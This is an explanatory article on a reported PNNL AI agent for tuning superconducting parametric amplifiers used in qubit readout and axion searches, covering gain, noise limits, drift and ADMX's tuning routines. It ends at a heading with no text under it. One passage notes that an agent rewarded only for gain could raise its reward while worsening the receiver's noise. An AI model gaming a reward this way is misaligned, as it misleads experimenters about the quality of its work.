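# PNNL's AI Agent for Tuning Quantum Parametric Amplifiers

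## What is a quantum-limited parametric amplifier?

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, are developing an AI system that automatically tunes quantum-noise-limited parametric amplifiers, according to an October 2026 report. PNNL's list of AI projects includes an "Autonomous Quantum Amplifier Workflow Optimization and Learning Framework".

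A parametric amplifier strengthens a weak signal by transferring energy to it from a strong tone, the pump, through a circuit element whose properties the pump varies. The amplifiers covered here are small superconducting circuits that work at microwave frequencies of a few gigahertz and are refrigerated to around 0.02 K. The best of them are "quantum-limited", meaning they add hardly more noise than the minimum quantum mechanics allows. They are used in superconducting quantum computers to read out qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Dark matter researchers use them to amplify the signal from haloscopes, detectors in which hypothetical particles called axions would turn into microwave photons in a cavity inside a strong magnet. Only superconducting qubits and other quantum-noise-limited devices are sensitive enough for an axion search, according to *Characterization and Automation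 of Quantum Electronics for Qubit-based Dark Matter Detector*, a 2020 conference poster about operating one such amplifier remotely.

### Why the first amplifier matters most

A microwave photon carries about a hundred-thousandth as much energy as a visible-light photon, as Devoret and Roy point out in *Introduction to Quantum-limited Parametric Amplification of Quantum Signals with Josephson Circuits* (2016). Ordinary electronics cannot detect a few such photons directly because anything warm emits its own microwaves. At 6 GHz, a room-temperature component adds about a thousand photons of noise to the same slice of time and frequency as a signal of a few photons.

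The signal can't simply be made stronger. In a haloscope, the axions (if they exist) set its power. In a quantum computer, the qubit limits it, as White and Naaman of Google Quantum AI describe in *Amplification at the quantum limit* (2023). Their team couples each qubit to a small resonator whose frequency shifts slightly with the qubit's state. A probe tone bounces off the resonator and returns with a phase that depends on whether the qubit is in state 0 or 1. A tone that is too strong can knock the qubit into a higher state and corrupt the computation. A safe power is around −125 dBm, or about 0.3 femtowatts, which at 6 GHz is about 80 photons per microsecond. The noise can't be averaged away, because the qubit may lose its energy within a microsecond, so the measurement has to finish within a few hundred nanoseconds and be right more than 99% of the time.

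White and Naaman say the best semiconductor amplifiers are almost ten times too noisy for this job. Three years later, MIT engineer O'Brien still lists them as too noisy and giving off too much heat for the refrigerator in the lecture slides *Nonlinear photon conversion and quantum limited amplifiers* (2026).

Semiconductor amplifiers do have a place in the receiver, though, as the second stage. An amplifier magnifies whatever reaches it, noise included, and then adds noise of its own. By the time the signal gets to the second amplifier it is already large, so the second amplifier's noise does proportionally less damage. Radio engineers express this with a formula named after Harald Friis of Bell Labs:

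T_sys = T_1 + T_2/G_1

Here T_sys is the system noise temperature, which is all the receiver's noise referred to its input and expressed as a temperature. Referring noise to the input means dividing the noise at the output by the total gain, so that it can be compared directly with the incoming signal. T_1 and T_2 are the noise temperatures of the first and second amplifiers, and G_1 is the power gain of the first, as a plain ratio, not in decibels. A third amplifier would add T_3/(G_1 G_2), which is usually too small to matter.

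If the second amplifier has a noise temperature of 3 K, it contributes 0.03 K when the first amplifier has a gain of 100 (20 dB) and 0.3 K when that gain is 10. At 6 GHz, 0.3 K is as much as all the noise that quantum mechanics makes unavoidable, which is why designers usually want about 20 dB from the first stage. The first amplifier's own noise temperature, T_1, is added in full, and nothing later in the chain can reduce it.

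Signal lost before the first amplifier cannot be recovered either. A cable or component with 1 dB of loss removes about a fifth of the signal power. O'Brien's noise budget for a well-known 2015 amplifier has separate entries for the isolator and coupler before it and for the amplifier after it.

### The pump, the signal and the idler

A superconducting parametric amplifier strengthens a signal by varying a circuit's inductance, the property by which the circuit opposes changes in current. A child standing on a swing does something similar by crouching and rising twice in every full swing. This changes the pendulum's effective length, and a small motion grows into a large one without a push. The amplifier is called "parametric" because inductance, like the pendulum's length, is a parameter of the system.

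The variable inductance is usually a Josephson junction, two pieces of superconductor separated by a very thin insulating barrier. The junction dissipates no energy, and its inductance depends on the current flowing through it. Devoret and Roy stress that this nonlinearity can dominate a circuit's behaviour even at the level of single photons. Some amplifiers instead use a thin superconducting film, whose "kinetic inductance" also changes with current.

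The pump, a microwave tone far stronger than the signal, makes the inductance rise and fall at a frequency f_p. When a signal at frequency f_s passes through this changing inductance, the two frequencies mix and produce a new tone, the idler, at f_p − f_s. The idler also mixes with the pump, which produces a tone at f_p − (f_p − f_s) = f_s. This tone is in step with the original signal and adds to it. The larger signal then produces a larger idler, which makes the signal larger still, with the pump supplying the energy for both.

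Energy conservation requires the idler. A pump photon has more energy than a signal photon, so when it converts into one, the remaining energy goes into an idler photon, and f_s + f_i = f_p. In many devices two pump photons convert together, so f_s + f_i = 2f_p. *Quantum-limited traveling-wave parametric amplifier based on DUV-defined planar structures* (Li, Scigliuzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes an amplifier of this second type with its pump at 6.688 GHz. A 5 GHz signal therefore has an idler at 8.376 GHz.

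How much gain does one get? For an amplifier built around resonant circuits, with everything at its ideal frequency, Devoret and Roy derive

G = ((1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²))²

where ρ compares how strongly the pump couples signal and idler with how quickly both leak out of the circuit. A stronger pump means a larger ρ. At ρ² = 0.5 the gain is 9, at 0.82 it is about 100, and at 0.90 it is 361. So near the gain that people want, raising ρ² by a tenth more than triples the output. At ρ = 1 the formula diverges. Past that point the circuit breaks into oscillation and produces tones with no signal present, and it is no longer an amplifier. The useful settings lie rather close to this edge, which is a large part of why anyone would want help with tuning.

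### The half photon nobody can avoid

Physicists began to study the quantum limits of amplifiers in the 1960s, when masers came into use as microwave amplifiers. Not all of the early arguments were sound. The review *Introduction to Quantum Noise, Measurement and Amplification* (2008) notes that a derivation from 1962 was not rigorously correct, and refers readers to Carlton Caves for the reasons. It was Caves who in 1982 gave the limit its standard form. An amplifier that treats all phases of the incoming wave alike must add noise, referred to its input, of at least

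(1/2)(1 − 1/G) photons.

The minimum added noise is zero with no gain (G = 1), 0.45 photons at a gain of 10, and 0.495 photons at a gain of 100, so in practice people say "half a photon". *Quantum Noise Limited Nonlinear Phase-Preserving Amplification of a Bosonic Mode* (2026) still treats this "Caves limit" as the benchmark for all quantum amplifiers.

The amplifier must add noise because of the uncertainty principle. Any wave has a cosine part and a sine part, called its quadratures. Like a particle's position and momentum, they cannot both have exact values. If an amplifier enlarged both equally and added no noise, its output would be large enough for ordinary instruments to measure each part as finely as anyone liked. Dividing by the gain would then give both parts of the original wave more precisely than quantum mechanics allows.

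*Quantum limits on phase-preserving linear amplifiers* (Caves, Combes and colleagues, 2012) gives the output amplitude as a_out = g·a_in + L†, where g² = G and L is the contribution from inside the amplifier. Every quantum wave amplitude must satisfy [a, a†] = aa† − a†a = 1. Multiplying by g alone would turn that 1 into G, so L must offset the difference, which requires [L, L†] = G − 1. L therefore has its own uncertainty relation, and its noise must be at least (G − 1)/2. Dividing by G to refer this noise to the input gives Caves's bound.

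Noise enters a parametric amplifier through the idler. Even when nothing is sent in at the idler frequency, a perfectly cold, empty line still has vacuum fluctuations of half a photon, and the pump mixes these into the signal with a weight of 1 − 1/G. This is exactly the minimum added noise, so an ideal parametric amplifier reaches the quantum limit. Caves and colleagues proved the stronger result that any linear phase-preserving amplifier, however it is built, is mathematically equivalent to a parametric one.

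The half photon of noise that an ideal amplifier adds equals the vacuum noise already present in a signal in its quietest possible state, so the amplifier doubles the noise and halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Caves and colleagues point out that measuring both parts of the wave at once adds at least as much noise even without an amplifier, so an ideal amplifier does no worse than the best possible measurement of that kind.

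An amplifier can avoid this limit when only one of the two parts is needed. If the pump frequency is exactly twice the signal frequency, the signal and idler coincide, and the amplifier enlarges one part of the wave while shrinking the other by the same factor. This "phase-sensitive" operation need not add any noise.

Multiplying a number of photons by hf/k converts it to a temperature, where h is Planck's constant, f the frequency and k Boltzmann's constant. The factor is 0.048 K per GHz, so one photon at 6 GHz corresponds to 0.29 K, and the amplifier's unavoidable half photon to 0.14 K. Many experimenters also count the half photon of vacuum noise that arrives with the signal, which brings the total to 0.29 K. Caves and colleagues instead define noise temperature as the actual temperature of a source that would account for the noise, which gives 0.26 K for an ideal high-gain amplifier at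 6 GHz. Because these conventions differ, comparing amplifiers in photons is safer near the quantum limit.

### Resonant and traveling-wave amplifiers

The older design is the Josephson parametric amplifier (JPA), which Bernard Yurke pioneered at Bell Labs in the 1980s. It is a resonant circuit made of a capacitor and one or more junctions. The signal enters the resonator, builds up as the pump adds energy to it, and leaves through the same port, where a circulator (a one-way microwave junction) separates it from the incoming wave. In many JPAs the junctions form a loop, and a current in a small coil sends magnetic flux through it. This flux bias shifts the frequency at which the device amplifies. The resonance makes the JPA simple and efficient but limits its bandwidth, which O'Brien gives as tens to hundreds of megahertz. More gain generally means less bandwidth. The JPA also overloads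 easily, since a large signal drives the junctions towards the highest current they can carry without resistance. White and Naaman's group replaced the usual pair of junctions with two arrays of 20 small junction loops each, which let the amplifier handle about 100 times as much power. They aimed to read up to six qubits through one device.

A traveling-wave parametric amplifier, or TWPA, has no resonator to confine the signal. Instead, the signal and pump travel together down a long superconducting line, which amplifies the signal along the way. Li and colleagues' line has 256 cells with eight junctions each, 2,048 in all, on a chip 6.6 mm square. The signal, idler and pump must stay phase-matched over the whole length, so each cell has a tiny extra resonator for this purpose. The traveling-wave design gives the amplifier a wide bandwidth, with more than 10 dB of gain over most of the range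 from 3 to 11 GHz, apart from a 600 MHz gap around the pump. It also tolerates several hundred times the power that arrives from a single qubit's resonator, so many qubits can share it. Between 4 and 8 GHz, it adds on average about 0.9 photons of noise, 0.4 more than the quantum limit. At 6 GHz, 0.9 photons is equivalent to a noise temperature of 0.26 K.

TWPAs have long been noisier than JPAs, but the gap is closing. O'Brien attributes the extra noise to materials that absorb some of the signal and unwanted mixing that scatters part of it to other frequencies. A newer MIT design suppresses the unwanted mixing by using larger junctions at both ends of the line. The whole measurement chain with this amplifier reached 83.6% of the efficiency of an ideal phase-preserving amplifier.

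The operator of either device has to choose an operating point, which consists of a pump frequency, a pump power and, on some models, a flux bias. The right operating point differs from device to device and changes over time.

### What makes a tuner an AI agent

A computer can search for the operating point in several ways, and only some of them involve an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using what it observes after each one.

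A fixed script steps the pump through a preset list of powers, records the gain at each and stops. If the amplifier's band has moved outside the range of the list, the script still runs to the end and returns useless data. An optimisation routine is more flexible. It takes a quantity to maximise, such as the signal-to-noise ratio, and a set of knobs, and picks each new setting based on earlier measurements. This is closed-loop tuning, and it does not require a language model or anything that most people would call an agent. In an early 2023 post, White and Naaman credited an intern, Andrea Iorio, with algorithms that automatically tune Google's amplifiers. But an optimiser works only with the quantity and knobs it was given, so it will keep adjusting the pump even if the signal has vanished because a cable came loose.

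An agent has a wider choice of actions. It might look at a plot of gain against frequency, judge that a dip comes from a bad connection, repeat one measurement to make sure, and then ask a person to check the cable. *Automating Experiments with Knowledge-Based AI Agents*, a conference abstract on superconducting quantum processors, argues for this approach on the grounds that existing automation often relies on rigid procedures that need frequent human intervention, and that success in an experiment can be hard to define in code. The proposed system uses language models, which can also interpret images, to work through multi-step procedures described in ordinary language and check the results. The idea has spread well beyond amplifiers. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with laser calibration on a quantum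 computer among the tasks it mentions.

In practice, one system can contain all of these. An agent may run a script to sweep the pump frequency, pass the promising region to an optimiser, and make its own decisions only when a result looks wrong.

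## What has PNNL reported about its AI system?

PNNL seems to have reported very little so far. The October 2026 report establishes only that researchers at the lab are developing the system, not that it works. There appears to be no public account of who leads the project, which amplifier the system tunes, what it measures, which settings it controls, who funds it, or whether it has run on real hardware. Such an account may well exist in an unnoticed conference abstract or technical report.

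The system's name on PNNL's project list is only a hint about how it works. "Workflow" suggests that it handles a whole sequence of steps, not only the search for one best setting, and "Learning" suggests that it improves with data. But the name would fit a language-model agent and an optimiser with a neural network inside it equally well, so it doesn't settle what kind of AI this is.

### Possible funding

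One plausible source of money is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that combines AI, supercomputers, quantum systems and scientific instruments. On 22 July 2026 PNNL announced that its researchers would take part in 42 of the programme's Phase I projects and lead 16 of them. Two of those it leads, "Harnessing AI to help tune quantum computers" and "Embedding AI into physics experiments to improve the path to discovery", might include an amplifier tuner, though the first could just as easily be about adjusting the qubits.

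If the amplifier work is one of these projects, it is small and at an early stage. Phase I awards range from $500,000 to $750,000, according to UC Riverside (2026), whose researchers are involved in two other projects. Phase I teams are supposed to design and demonstrate an AI research workflow and rigorously evaluate whether it helps, so some kind of test should follow.

On 8 October 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had expanded the programme again, adding twelve Phase II and six Phase I projects for a first-year total of 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The next day, PNNL ran a story about its part in five new "SI-Driven" projects (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). On 15 October, it ran another about a "skills release" that it had led with Berkeley Lab. According to an announcement carried by Targeted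 News Service, the release is public software that offers researchers reusable guidance and tools for building and evaluating AI systems. A team building an amplifier agent could presumably use it, but neither PNNL headline mentions amplifiers, and their appearance in the same month is only weak evidence of a link.

### A trained agent for one kind of amplifier

*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (February 2026) gives the closest technical description of such a system. It reports that researchers trained an agent to autonomously tune a kinetic-inductance TWPA, the kind that relies on a superconducting film. The agent measured the gain it achieved and received a reward proportional to that gain.

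This type of training is called reinforcement learning. The agent changes a setting, receives a reward based on the result, and over many repetitions learns to favour changes that lead to higher rewards. A trained agent can reuse what it learned from earlier attempts, whereas an ordinary optimiser starts each search from scratch.

Gain is easy to measure, but it is only part of what an experimenter wants. With a 3 K second amplifier, raising the first one's gain from 20 to 30 dB lowers the system noise by only 0.027 K. If the new setting increases the first amplifier's own noise by more than that, the agent gets a larger reward for making the receiver worse. A reward based on gain alone is a reasonable way to show that an agent can learn to work the controls, but it would not be enough for running an experiment.

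In 2025, PNNL physicist Christian Boutan received Department of Energy funding to study kinetic-inductance TWPAs in strong magnetic fields, for use in axion detection, according to his PNNL staff profile, *Christian Boutan*. This makes a connection between PNNL and the agent plausible, but it isn't enough to credit the lab with the agent, let alone to conclude that the agent is the system in the October report.

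The case for automating the job is clearer. ADMX, the Axion Dark Matter eXperiment, is a haloscope whose receiver uses a JPA as its first amplifier. According to *ML-HEQUPP*, most of the experiment's dead time (when it is not collecting data) comes from rebiasing that amplifier, which means finding its operating point again.

### What PNNL had done before

Boutan has belonged to the ADMX collaboration since 2011. In 2014 he started ADMX Sidecar, a smaller search at higher frequencies that was also used to test new technology. He has since worked to build up PNNL's own equipment for microwave quantum sensing at temperatures of thousandths of a kelvin.

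*Development of a Microwave Quantum Sensing Capability* (Lentz, Cain and Boutan, 2022) is an early report on that effort. With the new equipment, PNNL had working superconducting qubits that same year, so the lab has experience with both main uses of the amplifiers.

By May 2025 Boutan was explicitly arguing for AI. In a talk abstract published by the University of Hawaii (2025), he warned that future axion searches would probably reach "an intractable level of intricacy", and presented machine-learning tools for characterising, diagnosing and controlling cold radio-frequency experiments in strong magnetic fields. He promised proof-of-concept demonstrations, which are some way short of a system that runs a detector unattended.

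The difficulty comes from searching for heavier axions, which would produce higher-frequency photons. The talk's slides, *ML for axions*, show signal power falling and noise power rising as frequency increases. A cavity has to be smaller to resonate at a higher frequency. If its shape stays the same, doubling the frequency halves every dimension and leaves an eighth of the volume in which axions can turn into photons. Each photon also carries twice the energy, so the unavoidable half photon of noise corresponds to twice the noise temperature.

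A recent ADMX search covered 1.1 to 1.3 GHz. A cavity of the same shape at 6 GHz would have about 1/125 of the volume of one at 1.2 GHz. Physicists can recover some of the lost volume by combining several small cavities, but then all of them have to stay at the same frequency as the search moves from one frequency to the next, which Boutan's abstract calls "lock-step tuning". Each extra cavity gives the operators something else to adjust, and the amplifier already takes up much of their time.

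Calibration links an instrument's reading to the quantity it is supposed to measure. The temperature and magnetic field inside a haloscope change over time, and *ML-HEQUPP* notes that this sometimes makes the standard sensor calibrations invalid. In a 2025 paper, *Identifying environmentally induced calibration changes in cryogenic RF axion detector systems*, Boutan and two colleagues used deep neural networks to work on diagnosing these changes.

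A tuner depends on those readings. If the receiver's output drops by 1 dB, the amplifier may have drifted, and changing the pump power could be the right response. But if a component elsewhere in the receiver has warmed up and become more lossy, the same change might restore the output while moving the amplifier away from its best setting. A network that recognises the second case could keep the tuner from adjusting the pump. However, the paper is about recognising calibration changes, not correcting them.

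The kinetic-inductance project that began in 2025 could change the amplifier hardware. Magnetic fields disturb Josephson junctions, so haloscope builders have to shield Josephson amplifiers from the detector's magnet or place them some distance away. An amplifier that tolerated the field could sit closer to the cavity, with less cable in between to absorb the signal. A person or an automated system would still have to find its operating point and check how that point moves when the field changes.

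## Why are these amplifiers hard to tune and keep tuned?

A JPA has three controls, and changing one usually means readjusting the others. Near the useful settings, the gain rises so steeply that tiny errors matter, and the best settings shift with temperature, stray magnetic fields and signal frequency. A TWPA may have one fewer control, but its gain depends on what happens along a line of hundreds or thousands of junctions.

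### What the three controls do

Flux bias sets the frequency at which a JPA resonates. The two junctions in a loop act like a single junction whose critical current, the most it can carry without resistance, depends on the flux Φ through the loop. Khatiwada, Bowring and colleagues (2020), in *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment*, give it as

I_c = 2I_0 |cos(πΦ/Φ_0)|

where I_0 is the critical current of one junction and Φ_0 is the flux quantum, about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers. A lower critical current means a larger inductance, and so a lower resonant frequency. The frequency is highest at zero flux and falls as the flux approaches half a flux quantum.

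The curve is flat at the top and gets steadily steeper. If the junctions supply nearly all the inductance, then at a quarter of a flux quantum an error of 0.001 Φ_0 moves a 6 GHz resonance by about 9 MHz. A typical JPA's amplifying band is only 10 to 20 MHz wide. For a loop 10 micrometres on a side, that error is a magnetic field of about 20 nanotesla, less than a two-thousandth of the Earth's. An operator could stay near zero flux, where errors barely move the resonance, but would have almost no tuning range there.

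The pump frequency sets the centre of the amplified band. In ADMX's JPA, the pump and signal enter through the same line at nearly the same frequency, and the pump is strong enough to overwhelm the instrument that records the signal. For the 2018 run, the team kept the pump 375 kHz above the recorded band, which was only 49 kHz wide (Bartram, Braine and colleagues, 2020, *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment*). Other JPAs use a pump at about twice the signal frequency, which modulates the flux through the loops and is much easier to filter out.

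Pump power sets the gain, but it also shifts the resonance, because the junctions' inductance grows with the current through them. Raising the power to get more gain therefore moves the resonance away from the pump, and the operator has to change the flux bias or the pump frequency to realign them. *Fabrication of the impedance-matched Josephson parametric amplifier* (2019) maps this effect in a broadband type of JPA. The resonant frequency falls smoothly as the power rises, until the response jumps at a "bifurcation", where the circuit has more than one stable state. The best region of the map, with over 17 dB of gain across more than 300 MHz, lies just before the jump.

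### How steeply the gain rises

Devoret and Roy's gain formula shows roughly how exact the pump power must be. The formula depends on ρ, which is in effect the pump's amplitude divided by the amplitude at which the circuit starts to oscillate by itself. A gain of 20 dB needs a ρ of about 0.905, and raising the pump power by another 0.87 dB, or 22%, is enough to start the oscillation.

The loss of bandwidth at high gain is just as steep. *Controlling the dynamic range of a Josephson parametric amplifier* (2013) gives the bandwidth as roughly the linewidth of the resonator (the width of its resonance without amplification) divided by the square root of the gain. With a linewidth of 200 MHz, the two formulas give:

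| Change in pump power | Gain | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 dB | 16.7 dB | 29 MHz |
| none | 20 dB | 20 MHz |
| +0.4 dB | 25.3 dB | 11 MHz |
| +0.8 dB | 42 dB | 2 MHz |
| +0.87 dB | self-oscillation | none |

When the gain is around 20 dB, a 0.01 dB drift in pump power changes it by 0.1 dB. Around 30 dB, the same drift changes it by about 0.32 dB. In amplifiers that convert two pump photons together, such as ADMX's JPA, the coupling grows with the pump's power rather than its amplitude, which roughly doubles the sensitivity.

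A real amplifier would depart from the formula long before 42 dB, partly because of compression, in which a strong output takes a noticeable share of the pump's energy and the gain falls. Engineers usually quote the input power at which the gain has fallen by 1 dB. For the JPA in *Wireless Josephson parametric amplifier above 20 GHz* (2025), set to 20 dB of gain, that power is about −125 dBm. White and Naaman's safe readout power for a single qubit is about the same, so an amplifier with this limit would have no headroom for a second qubit. Flux bias can move the JPA's band anywhere between 21 and 23.5 GHz, but the band is typically only 3 MHz wide, so covering the range would take more than 800 operating points.

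Noise alone can compress an amplifier. When the team behind ORGAN, a haloscope in Western Australia, tried to calibrate its JPA with noise from a heated resistor, even slight heating saturated the amplifier. *Near-quantum-limited axion dark matter search with the ORGAN experiment around 26 μeV* (Quiskamp, Flower and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the JPA's limited power handling and its wide band, which lets in more noise. An operating point that works with a cold, quiet input may therefore fail with a warmer one.

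Designers can raise the power limit, but they may lose tuning range. In *Simple, High Saturation Power, Quantum-limited, RF SQUID Array-based Josephson Parametric Amplifiers* (2024), the designs that handled the most power reached 20 dB of gain only within a narrow range of flux, so adjusting the flux would hardly have extended their useful band.

Once the amplifier starts to oscillate, ordinary rules for adjusting the pump stop working. *First results from the HAYSTAC axion search* (2018), a thesis on a haloscope at Yale, describes a tuning routine that treats increases and decreases in pump power differently so it can leave this "supercritical" regime quickly.

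Some devices also have hysteresis, meaning that their state depends on their past settings as well as their present ones. Pogorzalek, Fedorov and colleagues (2016), in *Flux-driven Josephson Parametric Amplifiers*, measured five JPAs and found hysteresis in how the resonant frequency of three of them changed with flux. The same coil current can give different frequencies in such a device, depending on whether the operator reached it from above or below. A list of good settings therefore also needs to record how to approach each one.

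### What moves the best setting

Magnetic fields are a problem in a haloscope. ADMX's main magnet reaches 7.6 tesla, and the JPA sits about a metre above the magnet, inside a second coil that cancels most of the field. A cylinder of mu-metal, an alloy that diverts magnetic fields, shields the JPA from what remains. Shielding faults can be hard to spot. One of the high-power JPAs in the 2024 paper should have had its highest frequency at zero coil current but did not, and the offset persisted over several cooldowns. The cause was probably damage to an old magnetic shield.

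Superconductors can also trap magnetic flux and hold it after the outside field has changed. *Search for dark matter axions at 1-2 micro-eV with a RADES-DarkQuantum haloscope* (2026) describes a receiver with a different superconducting amplifier, the microstrip SQUID amplifier, which has two bias currents and no pump. The amplifier's best settings depend on the operating frequency, the temperature and the magnetic history, so the operators have to find them again periodically. The two currents interact slightly because the junctions are never identical, and reaching the optimum generally takes several rounds of adjustment.

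Temperature strongly affects JPAs. In ADMX's 2018 run, variations of 300 to 400 millikelvin were too large for stable gain. Vibration can also affect gain. The HAYSTAC team ran its detector at 127 millikelvin, although its refrigerator could go colder, because vibration strongly modulated the JPA's gain at lower temperatures. *Design and Operational Experience of a Microwave Cavity Axion Detector* (Al Kenany, Anil and colleagues, 2016) tentatively attributes this temperature dependence to the magnetic shielding of a nearby circulator, a kind of fault that adjusting the pump would not have removed.

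Gain drifts even when nobody changes the settings. *Non-degenerate pumping of superconducting resonator parametric amplifier with evidence of phase-sensitive amplification* (2025) reports a drift of 0.04 dB per hour in an amplifier without Josephson junctions and describes this as comparable to the drift in Josephson devices. If the drift continued in one direction, gain would change by about 1 dB in a day. By the ideal formula, a 0.1 dB drift in pump power would change the gain of a JPA set to 20 dB by the same amount.

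Haloscope operators also make deliberate changes. Nobody knows the axion's mass, so they have to keep shifting the cavity to a new frequency. HAYSTAC moves the cavity and pump together by about 100 kHz at a time, then optimises the flux bias and pump power again.

### How ADMX keeps its amplifier tuned

ADMX handles this by repeatedly searching for the best setting. In the run from January to October 2018, each data-taking cycle lasted about two minutes, during which automated scripts measured the cavity's resonance, recorded its output for 100 seconds and moved the tuning rods, typically shifting the resonance by 2 kHz. Every five to seven cycles, the scripts also stepped the JPA through a range of bias currents and pump powers, comparing gain and noise with the pump on and off. The setting with the lowest system noise temperature became the new operating point. In one scan that Khatiwada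 and colleagues published, the chosen setting was a bias current of −2.49 mA and a pump power of −1.703 dBm at the generator (less than −100 dBm at the chip), which gave a system noise temperature of 0.38 K.

The team searched so often mostly to guard against instability in the amplifier. The cavity's movement can't be the main reason, because seven steps of 2 kHz come to 14 kHz, and the JPA's band is around a thousand times wider. Between one search and the next, the SNR improvement typically changed by no more than 1 dB.

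In a table, Bartram and colleagues list rebiasing as 25% of the "time per iteration". If that means 25% of the whole run, each search took about four minutes. If it means 25% of only those cycles that included a search, each search took about 40 seconds, and searching took up about 5% of the run.

The lower figure, 5%, fits the amount of data better. The run produced 197,680 recordings of 100 seconds each, or 229 days of data. January to October has 304 days, so a 25% overhead would have left no time for anything else, and the team also stopped the search four times to calibrate the noise. Even at 5%, tuning took more time than any other step except recording, since the table lists each of the others at under 1%. The scripts tuned the amplifier once every five to seven cycles, so they must have tuned it roughly 28,000 to 40,000 times.

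Later runs used much the same method. *Search for "Invisible" Axion Dark Matter* (2021) reports gains from 15 to 30 dB across the frequency range after the bias current and pump power were fine-tuned. *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment around 3.3 μeV with Dine-Fischler-Srednicki-Zhitnitsky Discovery Ability* (2024) reports an average gain of 21 dB, with a spread of 1 dB, in the data that passed quality checks.

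ADMX's longest continuous run lasted from December 2023 to November 2024. *Search for Axion Dark Matter from 1.1 to 1.3 GHz with ADMX* (Carosi, Cisneros and colleagues, 2025) describes a sweep of bias current and pump power every five to ten cycles and reports a typical gain of 20 dB over 20 MHz. The system noise temperature averaged 0.59 K but varied a good deal. This tuning was already automatic, so an AI system would have to improve on a working script rather than on manual tuning.

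ORGAN used a simpler method. At each of 489 cavity frequencies, its software picked a suitable gain curve for the JPA, apparently from a set measured beforehand, and the gain stayed above 18 dB over most of the range. The search covered only 200 MHz and the JPA's band was around 100 MHz wide, so a few curves might have been enough. ADMX's amplifier has a narrower band, so it has to be tuned more precisely.

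### ADMX's trial of a traveling-wave amplifier

A TWPA appears to avoid much of this difficulty. It has no resonance to line up with the cavity, so the common type needs no flux bias, and a detector can scan a wide frequency range within its band. *Dark Matter Axion Search Using a Josephson Traveling Wave Parametric Amplifier* (Bartram, Braine and colleagues, 2021) reports the first axion search with a Josephson TWPA, which ADMX ran with its small Sidecar cavity. Boutan and several other PNNL researchers took part.

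The amplifier ran for about two weeks with only two controls, pump frequency and pump power. Its gain at the cavity's frequency stayed between 12 and 17 dB, and the SNR improvement stayed above 9 dB. Across frequencies, however, the gain rose and fell by about 10 dB, with peaks roughly 38 MHz apart, because the line's impedance did not quite match that of the junctions and some of the signal was reflecting. Changing the pump frequency moves these peaks, so the operators used it to place one at the cavity's frequency.

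The team still had to retune occasionally. Refilling the liquid helium shook the apparatus, and the cavity drifted from 4.7975 to 4.7990 GHz over the run although nobody was tuning it. Temperature changes also required adjustments. The team discarded the outer half of every 2 MHz spectrum because of distortions in the amplifier's gain.

Signal loss was another problem, and adjusting the pump could not fix it. The TWPA lost about half the signal power (3 dB), and only about 40% got through the TWPA and the cabling before it combined. The system noise temperature was 0.925 K, equivalent to about four photons at this frequency.

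The amplifier stopped working when someone accidentally raised the magnet current and the field around it reached 0.41 tesla, but it recovered fully after the team warmed it above 9.3 K, the temperature at which niobium stops superconducting. The trial showed that a TWPA can run for weeks in a haloscope. It did not show how much retuning a wide scan would need, because a sticking tuning rod confined the search to less than 3 MHz.

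### Phase matching, ripple and unwanted tones

Phase matching in a TWPA is difficult because the signal, idler and pump travel at slightly different speeds, and the pump's own strength alters those speeds. Bell (2025), in *Josephson Traveling-Wave Parametric Amplifier with Inverse Kerr Phase Matching*, gives approximate formulas for the gain with and without phase matching. If θ is the phase shift, in radians, that the pump accumulates along the line because of its own strength, then

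matched: G ≈ e^(2θ)/4

unmatched, near the pump frequency: G ≈ 1 + θ²

With θ = 3, the matched gain is about 100 (20 dB) and the unmatched gain is 10 (10 dB), so keeping the waves in step gives about ten times as much amplification for the same pump power and line length.

Small resonators along the line, like those in Li and colleagues' amplifier, restrict the choice of pump frequency, leave a gap around the pump, and can make the gain uneven. Instead of resonators, Bell's amplifier uses junction loops whose nonlinearity changes sign with flux, so the right combination of flux bias and pump power cancels the mismatch. It reached 20 dB of gain over 3 GHz, with 1.5 photons of added noise.

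The drawback is that flux bias is again a control, and it now determines both the nonlinearity and the line's impedance, which has to be near 50 ohms to match the cables. The match was good at half a flux quantum, but at zero flux, reflections produced a clear ripple. A better material, with lower loss, can also make an amplifier harder to tune. Bell notes that low-loss TWPAs are more prone to ripple because loss damps the reflected waves.

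Theory does not always predict where the good settings are. In *Field-induced phase-matching in Josephson traveling wave parametric amplifiers*, Bazulin, Gandorfer and colleagues (2026) tested a line of 912 junction loops. With the pump at 12 GHz, calculations for a single loop put the best flux at 0.354 flux quanta above or below each whole number. The amplifier had no gain at those points near zero flux, and gain appeared only when the team increased the flux to about six flux quanta or more.

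The team's explanation is that the superconducting film concentrates the magnetic field unevenly, so loops at the edge of the chip receive 22% less flux than those at the centre. At a large enough flux, the nonlinearity has opposite signs in different parts of the line, which keeps the phase mismatch from building up. The team measured the device over a wider frequency range and ruled out two other explanations. At its good settings, the amplifier had low noise, averaging 0.32 to 0.45 photons above the quantum limit. The uncertainty was almost as large as this excess at one pump frequency and about half as large at the other. A search limited to settings near the theoretical optimum, close to zero flux, would have missed the good ones, and the device would have seemed broken.

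*Performance optimization of cascaded traveling wave Josephson parametric amplifiers* (Lilja, Mukhanova et al., 2026) describes two TWPAs connected in series, an arrangement in which unwanted tones become a serious problem. The first amplifier adds an idler to each signal, and the second makes another idler from each of those two tones, so one input typically produces three idlers. Amplified noise is just as troublesome. Quantum noise over a 4 GHz band is about −107 dBm, and most TWPAs compress between −110 and −100 dBm, so a first stage with only 10 dB of gain can saturate the second even with no signal present.

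Lilja and colleagues put a filter between the amplifiers that passes only 5 to 6 GHz, and chose the two pump frequencies so that the filter would remove the unwanted idlers. They reached nearly 30 dB of gain over about 1 GHz, with added noise close to the quantum limit and 1 dB compression at −101 dBm. But the filter also caused reflections, and the first amplifier's gain varied by up to 2 dB around its 12 dB average. The first amplifier could reach 15 dB alone, but at that gain its noise pushed the second into compression. Switching on the second pump may also slightly shift the first amplifier's operating point. They therefore recommend choosing a setting where small changes have little effect, which may not be the one with the highest gain.

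## How can you tell that an amplifier is well tuned?

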